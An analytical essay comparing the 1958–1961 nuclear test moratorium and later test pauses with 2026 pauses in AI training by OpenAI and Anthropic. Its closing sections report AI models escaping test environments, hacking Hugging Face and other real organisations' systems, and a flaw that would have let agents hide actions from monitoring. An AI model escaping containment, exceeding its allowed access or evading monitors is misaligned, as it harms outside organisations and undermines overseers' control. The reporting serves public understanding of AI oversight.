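American officials settled on the main lesson well before Kennedy announced it. In October 1961 India was preparing a United Nations resolution that would probably call for a new pause without controls. In *Letter from Seaborg to Rusk, October 7*, Seaborg (1961) urged Secretary of State Dean Rusk to oppose any such pause, whether limited or unlimited, and with or without negotiations.

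Seaborg argued that the United States had gone 34 months without knowing whether the Soviets were testing in secret. He also argued that even if they were not, they could prepare for tests during a pause, while an open society had to limit its preparations. Finally, he argued that a time limit would give little protection, because the parties would keep extending the pause until it suited the Soviet Union to end it, unless Washington took the blame for refusing an extension.

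The third argument fit the events of 1959 fairly well. Eisenhower's one-year suspension had become open-ended because no government wanted to be the one to end it.

Rusk agreed with Seaborg. At the October meeting of Kennedy's advisers, Arthur Dean, the negotiator at Geneva, suggested a pause of perhaps sixty days while the parties bargained. Rusk said the United States should offer to sign a treaty at once but have no part in a "moratorium hoax". McNamara worried that the Soviets would complete their test series and then accept an unpoliced pause, so the Americans would have gained nothing from their restraint.

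Most other governments drew the opposite conclusion. The General Assembly passed the Indian resolution on 6 November by 71 votes to 20, with eight abstentions, according to an editor's note to Rusk's *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Kennedy* (1961). The Soviet Union and the Western nuclear powers all voted against it. When talks resumed at Geneva on 28 November, Dean said there was "no chance whatsoever" of an American promise not to test before a treaty.

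The Soviet government had also hardened its position. Dean reported that his Soviet counterpart, Semyon Tsarapkin, told him over lunch on 30 November that the tests had shown the United States was "definitely not ahead". Tsarapkin also said that, given the existing tension, Moscow would accept neither control posts nor on-site inspections. He had an obvious reason to boast to an adversary, but his remarks on inspection matched the new Soviet policy of relying on national technical means alone.

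In his March address, Kennedy said the United States now knew enough "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He said his government had studied whether it could protect itself by keeping its own tests ready and found this impossible, because top scientists would not stay focused on an experiment that might never take place, and large laboratories could not wait indefinitely for another country to break its word. He would cancel the Pacific series only if the Soviet Union signed a fully effective treaty before the tests began.

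An uninspected moratorium left two problems, secret tests and secret preparations for open ones. Inspectors could have reassured Washington about secret tests, but as far as later evidence shows, there were none. The Soviet Union had instead prepared in secret and then tested openly, and the treaty the United States was offering did not forbid preparations. Seaborg told his colleagues in November that secret preparation worried him most. Bundy asked whether they could add something to the treaty to prevent it, and nobody had an answer. When Charles Stelle, Dean's deputy, proposed that the Americans prepare as well, Seaborg called that unworkable. Bundy agreed that it would be hard to prepare for tests the country had promised by treaty not to conduct.

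Inspection was therefore a good remedy for the uncertainty of 1959–1961 but a poor one for the way the pause ended. A treaty would have made the breach more serious, and foreign staff at control posts might have noticed signs of a build-up, but neither would have prevented a determined government from repeating the surprise of 1961.

### What the 1963 treaty changed

Kennedy did not keep strictly to his own rule. In January 1963, he postponed underground shots in Nevada while talks were under way. He stressed in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (Kennedy, 1963) that the testers would stay ready and that he would not accept another indefinite moratorium. On 10 June he announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere so long as others held back (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Big 3 OK A-Ban Talks In Moscow; U.S. Sets Moratorium on Tests*,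 1963). This was an uninspected moratorium, which he had ruled out fifteen months earlier, but unlike the 1958 pause it did not cover underground tests, the kind that had caused most of the uncertainty.

By then the comprehensive ban had failed again over inspections, although the two sides had come close to agreeing on how many to allow. Burr and Montford report that Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five a year, while Khrushchev would accept no more than three. In August 1962 the United States and Britain had said they would accept a narrower treaty if nothing wider was possible. Khrushchev rejected this until the late spring of 1963, then agreed to it in Moscow in July.

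The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but permits them underground if no radioactive debris leaves the country. It requires no control posts or inspections. Kennedy and Macmillan had offered much the same terms two days after the pause collapsed, but only for the atmosphere and without a treaty. In November 1961, Kennedy's advisers agreed not to repeat that offer or accept it from the Soviets. By 1963 the United States had completed its own series of atmospheric tests, which made the bargain easier to accept.

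Under the treaty, each party relies on its own monitoring. Such monitoring had worked tolerably well in the lower atmosphere for years. Relying on it in space was partly a bet on new equipment, since American stations in 1961 could detect almost nothing at high altitude. By the usual account, the United States launched its first two satellites for detecting nuclear explosions in October 1963, a week after the treaty took effect.

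The treaty also settled some questions that the declarations of 1958–1960 had left to each government. It covers every nuclear explosion in the forbidden environments, including any carried out for civil engineering. It does not define a nuclear explosion precisely, but that matters less because small laboratory experiments can continue underground. According to the text printed in Kennedy's *Joint Statement by the Heads of Delegations* (1963), a party may withdraw if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but it must give the others three months' notice. The Soviet Union had given less than two days' notice before it resumed testing in 1961.

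Three months' notice would not have been enough in 1961, when the United States took nearly six months to go from announcing preparations to firing an atmospheric shot. Notice also would not help if a government broke the treaty outright. The United States therefore adopted its own safeguards, largely to satisfy the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose opposition could have defeated the treaty in the Senate. The Chiefs supported ratification on condition that underground testing continue and national monitoring improve. By the usual account there were four safeguards: an active underground test programme, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and better detection. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19.

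The third safeguard was very nearly what Kennedy had called impossible in March 1962, but the laboratories now had other tests to carry out. The United States held 45 tests in 1964 and 38 in 1965, so designers and instrument crews stayed in practice, and nobody had to treat preparing for a test as a sign of bad faith. To stay ready for atmospheric tests, Sandia, the weapons-engineering laboratory in New Mexico, fitted out three aircraft as flying laboratories and rehearsed with the Air Force. Its scientists also used the planes to study solar eclipses and cosmic rays, which gave them real results even though atmospheric testing never resumed.

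The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but Burr and Montford conclude that it also helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine. France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980. The United States maintained a programme to keep itself ready to resume atmospheric testing, but by 1974 officials saw little chance of that happening and cut the funding sharply. The programme closed the following year.

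## Why have later pauses in nuclear testing lasted longer?

The Soviet Union last exploded a nuclear device on 24 October 1990, and the United States on 23 September 1992. No treaty in force bans all underground tests, yet by mid-November 2026 neither the United States nor Russia had announced another test. Their shared pause had lasted 34 years, compared with 34 months in 1958–1961, so the earlier pause cannot have failed only because it was informal. The later pause began as the Cold War was ending, when both governments had less need for tests, better substitutes for them and better instruments for monitoring each other. Relations have since deteriorated badly, and in October 2025 the American president called for testing to resume.

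### The Soviet halt of 1985–1987

By the usual account, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He promised not to resume before the end of the year, and to wait longer if the United States also stopped. President Reagan declined. His administration argued that the Soviet Union had rushed through its own tests beforehand, that nobody could adequately verify the halt, and that the United States needed to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons.

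Gorbachev extended the halt several times while the United States conducted about two dozen tests. In December 1986 his government said it would resume testing after the first American test of the new year. That test took place on 3 February 1987, and the Soviet Union tested on 26 February. Moscow had announced what would end its halt and then waited for it to happen, which it had not done in 1961.

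The halt failed because it had no partner, and a treaty would have failed too, because the American defence establishment had opposed a full ban for years. The National Security Archive (2013) has published some of the papers documenting this opposition. In 1973 John Foster, the former director of Livermore, argued that the United States had to test new low-yield weapons and keep its experienced scientists interested. When President Jimmy Carter wanted an "early and instant" end to testing in 1977, his Secretary of Defense, Harold Brown, asked for another year and a half to finish the tests already planned. Carter's talks with Moscow eventually stalled.

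The Soviet halt did have one lasting result. In July 1986, by the usual account, American seismologists working with the NRDC set up instruments near the Semipalatinsk test range in the Soviet Union, which had refused foreign control posts in 1961.

### How the present pauses began

The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test almost a year before it declared a moratorium. The test, of eight charges with a yield of 70 kilotons, took place on Novaya Zemlya, according to ABC Color's *Rusia advierte contra la reanudación de pruebas nucleares en el mundo* (2026). By then, protesters in Kazakhstan had made the Semipalatinsk range almost unusable, and it closed on 29 August 1991 after 456 tests. Gorbachev declared a one-year moratorium that October, and Boris Yeltsin extended it for Russia.

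France suspended its tests in April 1992. The U.S. Congress forced a halt on a reluctant President George H. W. Bush. By the usual account, the law he signed in October 1992 stopped tests for nine months, then allowed up to fifteen, mainly for safety, until September 1996, when testing would end permanently unless another country was testing. President Bill Clinton conducted none of those tests. In July 1993 he extended the halt on condition that no other country tested first. China tested that October, but Clinton extended the halt again.

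China's tests gave Washington a better excuse to resume testing than France's had given Moscow in 1961, because Clinton had said only three months earlier that the United States might resume if another country tested. He didn't use the excuse, which suggests that an outsider's test ends a pause only when one of the parties already wants to test.

In June 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced that France would carry out a last series of tests in the Pacific, to complete work on a new warhead and collect data for computer simulations. France conducted six tests between September 1995 and January 1996, amid protests around the world, and has not tested since. The United States and Russia did not resume testing in response.

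American laboratories had more data to work from during later pauses. *Good news* (Lendon, 2026) cites the Arms Control Association's count of 1,030 tests by the United States, 715 by the Soviet Union, 210 by France and 45 by China. The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests* reported that the United States has relied on supercomputer models and laboratory experiments instead of nuclear tests since 1994, and that the Defense and Energy Departments certify the stockpile every year. In 1959, by contrast, Los Alamos found that it could not determine by computer whether a weapon was safe.

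A country with this much data may even gain from a general halt. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reported that specialists think other countries would resume full tests if the United States did, which would give them a chance to catch up. In 1958, Eisenhower's science advisers made a similar case for a ban.

### A treaty without legal force

The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) on 10 September 1996. It forbids all nuclear explosions, but it enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reported 179 parties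 to the treaty.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still has some effect, because international law bars signatories from acting against its purpose while they decide whether to ratify. The present pauses are therefore less informal than the 1958 moratorium. However, the United States and Russia had both refrained from testing for the four years before the treaty opened for signature in September 1996, which was already longer than the 1958 moratorium lasted.

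The CTBTO, an organisation in Vienna, has also built most of the treaty's monitoring network. Of 337 planned facilities, 307 were operating in February 2026. The network detects waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and samples the air for radioactive particles and gases. According to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026), it can detect an explosion of about 500 tons or more. In 1961, the smallest underground explosion that American stations could detect was 5,000 to 10,000 tons.

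Seismologists can detect smaller explosions at a known test site, where they can compare a new signal with records of old explosions. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites an estimated detection threshold of a few tons or less. Decoupling also looks less effective than Albert Latter's 1959 figure of a 300-fold reduction in signal suggested. The largest reduction on record is 70-fold, in salt, and the US National Academies expected only 20- to 40-fold in hard rock.

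The treaty would also allow on-site inspections once it enters into force. Until then, a government that suspects a very small test has no right to inspect the site, just as in 1961.

### How the superpowers handled leaks after 1963

Some underground tests vented gas or particles through the ground, and the wind carried them abroad despite the 1963 treaty's clause against debris crossing borders. The negotiators had never discussed how to interpret that clause. The United States took it to cover both gases and particles, while the Soviet Union took it to cover only particles.

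In January 1965 the US Air Force collected debris from a Soviet test over the Far East. CIA and State Department officials thought the test had violated the treaty, but Glenn Seaborg of the AEC did not. Secretary of State Dean Rusk raised it with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and acknowledged that it might have been an accident. Dobrynin replied that no debris had left the Soviet Union. After two more leaks in late 1966, American officials proposed talks to settle what the treaty's clause on debris meant. Dobrynin asked them to stop bringing up such incidents, because others could exploit them to undermine the treaty.

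The United States had leaks too. On 18 December 1970 a Nevada test called Baneberry sent a radioactive cloud 8,000 feet up, and Canada detected particles from it. When Dobrynin complained, an American official handed him a note about Soviet leaks that same month. The Americans then stopped underground testing for six months and worked on containing their explosions better.

In December 1971 a State Department official told a British diplomat that both superpowers benefited from the "existing gentlemen's agreement against publicizing venting incidents". He counted six radioactive leaks from Soviet tests in the previous year. The United States protested secretly about some of them because it wanted a record to show Congress and hoped to encourage better containment. It did not acknowledge its secret protests until May 1986.

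Quiet handling kept the disputes from threatening the treaty, but it did little to stop the leaks. The National Security Archive describes venting as a continuing problem for the Soviet programme, and people downwind learned little about it. Quiet handling also depended on conditions that a moratorium may lack. Both governments wanted to keep testing underground, and a leak gave neither a military advantage. A secret test during a full halt could give one side an advantage, so the other would have more reason to go public.

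### Does "no tests" mean zero yield?

The CTBT does not define a nuclear explosion, so what it bans depends on what the negotiators understood by the term. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30*, the treaty is usually read as banning any experiment that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. *The CTBT at 30* applies the same standard to the declared moratoria.

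In a chain reaction, each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. If each fission causes *k* more on average, the number of fissions in the *n*th generation is proportional to *k* to the power *n*. After 100 generations, the reaction has shrunk to 0.6 percent of its starting size if *k* is 0.95, or grown about 130-fold if *k* is 1.05. An experiment is subcritical if *k* stays below 1 and supercritical if *k* exceeds 1. The name "zero yield" is slightly misleading, since even a permitted subcritical experiment releases a trace of nuclear energy.

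This rule is stricter than the one-pound limit Eisenhower approved in 1959. Any of the Los Alamos experiments of 1960 and 1961 that became supercritical would have violated it. By the usual account, Clinton adopted it in August 1995, after his administration had considered allowing such experiments.

The rule is almost impossible to check from outside, though a physicist in the laboratory can tell whether an experiment breaks it. A barely supercritical experiment may release less energy than a pound of TNT, far too little for a distant seismometer to detect. The State Department has repeatedly accused Russia of breaking the rule. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* quotes a finding that Russian experiments "created nuclear yield" and were inconsistent with "the U.S. 'zero-yield' standard". Russia denies testing, but it does not count hydronuclear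 experiments as tests, so the accusation could be true even if Russia has done nothing resembling a weapons test.

Such experiments have limited military value. According to a 2012 National Academies report that Liang summarises, they help mainly with safety and checking simple fission designs. Tests between 100 tons and a kiloton are more worrying because they can help develop better implosion weapons.

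### The dispute of 2025–2026

On 30 October 2025, President Donald Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, tests nuclear weapons, and that some listeners thought he meant missile tests. A few days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright reportedly said that the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions.

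On 5 November President Vladimir Putin ordered preparations for possible Russian tests, and officials were to ready the range on Novaya Zemlya. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that Russia would resume testing only if Washington did so first, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). This resembles the Soviet pledge of August 1959 and has the same weakness, because it does not define what would count as an American test. Putin's own warning referred to a full-scale test, according to Kommersant's *МИД РФ счел «туманными» перспективы вступления в силу запрета ядерных испытаний*.

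The United States could not have tested quickly in any case. Euronews' *بعد ثلاثة عقود.. الولايات المتحدة تستأنف اختبار الأسلحة النووية بأمر من ترامب* (2025) cited a Congressional Research Service estimate that the country would need 24 to 36 months to test after a presidential order. In 1961 it needed two weeks for a small underground shot. The delay gives diplomats time, but it would also make the United States slow to answer a Russian test.

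On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's undersecretary for arms control, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test at Lop Nur, its old test site, on 22 June 2020. He said China had muffled the explosion and had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American testing. DiNanno also repeated the charge that Russia had conducted supercritical tests, according to KRDO.

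Floyd answered the same day that his network had recorded nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. American officials then said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles away, had picked up a magnitude 2.75 event. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, according to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*.

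In a second statement, on 17 February, Floyd (2026) said that the network had detected two very small events twelve seconds apart, too weak for anyone to establish their cause from its data alone. Their published coordinates are almost 60 kilometres apart, which is hard to reconcile with a single explosion, though seismologists can locate such weak events only roughly. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, could neither confirm nor refute the charge. It found a pattern of waves that could point to an explosion, but warned that an earthquake can produce the same pattern at a single station.

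A rough calculation shows why the record cannot settle the matter. In the American formula of 1960, two units of magnitude correspond to a thousandfold difference in yield. Scientists have at different times assigned 2.5 to 19 kilotons to magnitude 4.75, so magnitude 2.75 would correspond to 2.5 to 19 tons. If China muffled the explosion 20- to 40-fold, the true yield would have been between 50 and 760 tons. The formula was never meant for such small events, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful. The range includes the hundreds of tons that DiNanno mentioned, but only if we assume the concealment that is in dispute.

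DiNanno told the Senate in March that Russian and Chinese testing put the United States at an "intolerable" disadvantage. Robert McNamara made a similar argument in July 1961, but he admitted that he did not know whether the Soviets were testing. In February, PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) noted that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the US charge that China had tested. DiNanno also said that the administration had not decided what its own testing programme would look like, and he did not rule out full underground explosions.

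No country is known to have resumed testing since. In September Russia said it was still observing its moratorium. On September 30 the NNSA, the agency that runs the American weapons laboratories, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). In October *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that Washington was pressing Beijing for mutual visits. In November a Russian diplomat, Mikhail Ulyanov, urged the nuclear states to keep strictly to their moratoria, but called it "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing.

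### What four pauses can show

| | 1958–1961 | Soviet halt, 1985–1987 | French halt, 1992–1995 | US and Russian halts since 1990–1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 34 months | 19 months | 41 months | Over 34 years in common |
| Basis | Separate declarations | One government's offer | One government's declaration | Declarations and a US law; since 1996 also a signed treaty not in force |
| Need for tests | High: new missile warheads, safety faults | High, in Washington's view | One new warhead, data for simulation | Low after more than 1,700 tests |
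| Substitutes | Few | Limited | Simulation not ready | Computer models, subcritical experiments |
| Monitoring of underground tests | 5 to 10 kilotons, without identification | Better; American seismologists near Semipalatinsk from 1986 | Better still | About 500 tons anywhere |
| Political tension | Berlin crisis | High but easing | Low | Low at first, high by 2025 |
| Testing outside the pause | France | United States and others | China | China until 1996, then India, Pakistan and North Korea |
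| Ending | Soviet tests after two days' notice | Soviet tests after the event Moscow had named | Six French tests, then a permanent halt | None by mid-November 2026 |

A single long pause shows that an informal halt need not collapse quickly. Why it lasted is harder to establish, because the need for tests fell and the monitoring, the politics and the substitutes for testing all improved within a few years of each other.

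Luck may have played a part. Suppose all four pauses had the same constant risk of ending. Three ended over a combined total of about 504 months, which suggests one ending every 168 months. The chance that a given pause would survive 410 months, as the American and Russian one has, is then *e* to the power −410/168, or about 9 percent, and the chance that at least one of the four would last that long is about 30 percent. Four cases are therefore too few to prove much, so any explanation has to rest on what governments did and the reasons they gave.

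Of these reasons, the reduced need for tests seems the most important. France resumed testing despite the good monitoring and favourable politics of the early 1990s, because it had a warhead to finish and its simulation programme lacked data. It stopped once it had finished the warhead and collected the data. Tests by other countries seem less important, since the American and Russian pause has continued despite tests by France and four others. Better monitoring probably helped, but it has not prevented accusations about explosions too small for the network to identify.

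The effect of political tension is harder to judge. The current pause began when relations were unusually good and has so far continued as they worsened, which suggests that a crisis alone does not end it. But the Berlin crisis of 1961 came when many weapon designs were still untested, and neither government has faced both conditions at once since 1992.

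## Which pauses on AI training resemble the moratorium?

No pause on AI training so far closely resembles the moratorium of 1958–1961. In the second half of 2026, two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, stopped or postponed parts of their own training for between eleven days and six weeks or more. Each company decided on its own when to stop and resume, and other developers carried on. The nearest nuclear precedent is the American halt after the Baneberry leak of 1970, when one government stopped testing because of its own accident and resumed when it was satisfied. Employees and company heads have proposed a joint slowdown of AI training, but none had begun by the end of November 2026.

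AI training has stages, so a developer can pause part of it and continue the rest. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the text in an enormous dataset. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, and the training software adjusts it towards whatever scores well. A developer can halt either stage alone, or halt both and keep selling the models it already has.

### The six-month call of 2023

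In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter to all AI laboratories. Its signatories asked them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. By the usual account, no major laboratory paused and no government intervened. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

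On paper, the pause proposed in the 2023 open letter is the closest of the AI cases to 1958, since rivals would have stopped together for a stated minimum time. The letter gave no way to measure whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4", just as no government in 1958 had defined a test.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023. He says the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show such behaviour, and he believes that an extra year or two spent studying it could greatly reduce the risk. His objection to a research pause in 2023 is reasonable, but the letter also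 asked for shared safety rules and better public oversight, and work on those could have started without more capable models.

### OpenAI's halts of August and September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI explained its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its second reason for caution was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules.

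Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon allowed code execution again with restrictions, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned RL run on hold. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research, and work on customer products continued.

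OpenAI gave no end date for the hold on the large run. It wanted to validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend, but it did not say how much evidence would be enough. A later company statement, *Path to Astra*, dates the restart to 28 August, ten days after the announcement. OpenAI announced no role for outsiders in the decision, saying only that it intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed.

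The halt evidently slowed OpenAI's research. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covered. Nobody outside the company could confirm these claims. OpenAI also adopted a rule for individual alarms. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company-wide halt had no comparable deadline or test.

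The next halt began after an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September through a gap in the filtering of internet addresses, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and tested its defences by having teams of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, try to break out of the research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and badly configured services, some of which let them reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the faults and resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

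OpenAI disclosed the resumption on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so for about three weeks the public had not been told that the pause was over. A promise like Eisenhower's in December 1959, to announce any resumption in advance, would have ruled out this delay.

Outsiders examined OpenAI's systems in 2026 but had no say over the September pause. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in the systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they said on 22 October that they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, describes the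 company's procedures and covers the training pause and the decision to hold back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. It names only internal bodies as possible reviewers of such decisions.

### Anthropic's partial halt and its November delay

Anthropic's halt in the summer of 2026 was narrower. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and, for several weeks, paused the RL environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) that it considered higher-risk. A month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. The company itself decided which environments to pause, and other training could continue.

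On 30 November Anthropic announced a delay closer to a declared moratorium. It had postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company wanted better protection against the theft of its models and stronger evidence that they behaved well. Amodei said that no safety incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

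Smaller research projects continued during the delay. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reported that Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of another during testing. Amodei wrote that the company would extend the delay if it was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Like Eisenhower's one-year suspension, this pause has a review date, but Anthropic alone will decide whether the progress is satisfactory.

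Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where only a few months often separate the leading American companies, and where Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to twelve months. Six weeks is about 12 to 23 percent of that Chinese lag, and nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival. These proportions probably overstate the loss, since Anthropic kept doing research and had released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Still, the delay was a greater sacrifice than the Soviet halt of March 1958 was at first, because Anthropic says it had planned to begin pretraining in November, while the Soviet halt began between test series.

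### How the conditions for pausing have changed

The companies made these halts in response to particular events or new internal standards. They had also published general policies on when they would stop, and those policies now depend more on what competitors do.

By the usual account, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, committed it to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards. A rewritten policy took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had already made a similar exception. Since April 2025, by the usual account, its Preparedness Framework has allowed it to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite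 its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting that framework in August 2026. In the same weeks, OpenAI judged that Astra might have reached the framework's critical threshold.

The case for such exceptions is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But a rule that depends on having a lead cannot produce a joint pause. If every developer adopted Anthropic's condition, at most one could have a significant lead over all the others, so at most one would have to stop, and in a close race none would. In the declarations of 1958 and 1959, by contrast, the American and Soviet governments each offered to hold back from testing as long as the other side did, so both could hold back at once.

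Anthropic's November delay at least fits its revised policy, since it came when the company was doing well against its rivals. Amodei does not present it as a step towards a general halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology will bring great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

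That promise has no external test. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a detailed response, the blogger Zvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely or how he would find out that it could not. Zvi also wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. This matters because the argument about authoritarian states counts against a pause that leaves them out, but has much less force against a reciprocal one, unless they would cheat. Amodei's other two reasons would still apply, and Zvi suspects that Amodei thinks they are enough.

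### Proposals to slow down together

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter on slowing the most advanced development, and Amodei's September essay links to it where he introduces the phrase "pacing the frontier". He proposes three steps:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of its own employees. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
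- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously.

Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training", so his plan is closer to a speed limit than to a moratorium. He warns that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The three governments in the 1958 moratorium did not face this obstacle.

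Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and said that his company would also admit evaluators. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk endorsed the essay but added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding a finished model keeps customers from misusing it, but it would not have prevented the July break-in, because the models attacked Hugging Face during a test.

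Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public. A slowdown tends to suit whoever is ahead. Eisenhower's science advisers argued in 1958 that a test ban would favor the United States because it was ahead, and Amodei likewise argues that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the commercial advantage of companies or of the United States. Rivals therefore have reason to distrust the proposal, though that does not make the safety argument wrong. By November, Amodei was warning against relying on self-regulation.

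Anthropic has carried out its evaluator pledge at least in part. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data and certain details of how the models are built.

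Zvi welcomes the arrangement but thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. The published redactions partly support this view. OpenAI's progress on its own pledge is less clear. METR and Redwood reviewed its systems in a pilot, but the reports do not describe a permanent team like the one at Anthropic.

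In his November essay, Amodei asked for legislation on risk assessment, independent testing, embedded evaluators, limits on using AI to build more powerful AI, and the general pace of development. Regulators could block a company's internal training as well as a model's release. He also proposed that the law require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days at first before using a new model to help build a stronger successor. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The proposed legal wait is four to six times as long, which gives a rough idea of how much competition limits voluntary restraint.

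### Washington and Beijing

In 1958 Eisenhower overruled weapons laboratories that wanted to keep testing. The positions were nearly reversed in 2026, when heads of AI companies called for a slower pace and President Donald Trump refused. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter essay by Alberto, quotes Trump's answer that "whoever wins AI wins".

American legislation has largely stalled. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reports that Republicans in Congress followed Trump's lead, but that Democrats will control both chambers from January and their leaders have joined calls for a bill. The White House could still resist it. In September, the administration persuaded the leading companies to sign a voluntary accord. In it, as Anthropic notes, they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators,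 but that pledge does not commit them to train more slowly.

Judging from the press, the Chinese reaction to Amodei's September essay was hostile. In an editorial that Alberto quotes, the state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. An editorial is not a government decision, but the complaint has some basis. Amodei's plan combines safety talks with China and continued American export controls, so China would be discussing restraint with a country that was also restricting its access to technology. The Soviet government raised a similar objection when it described inspection as a cover for espionage.

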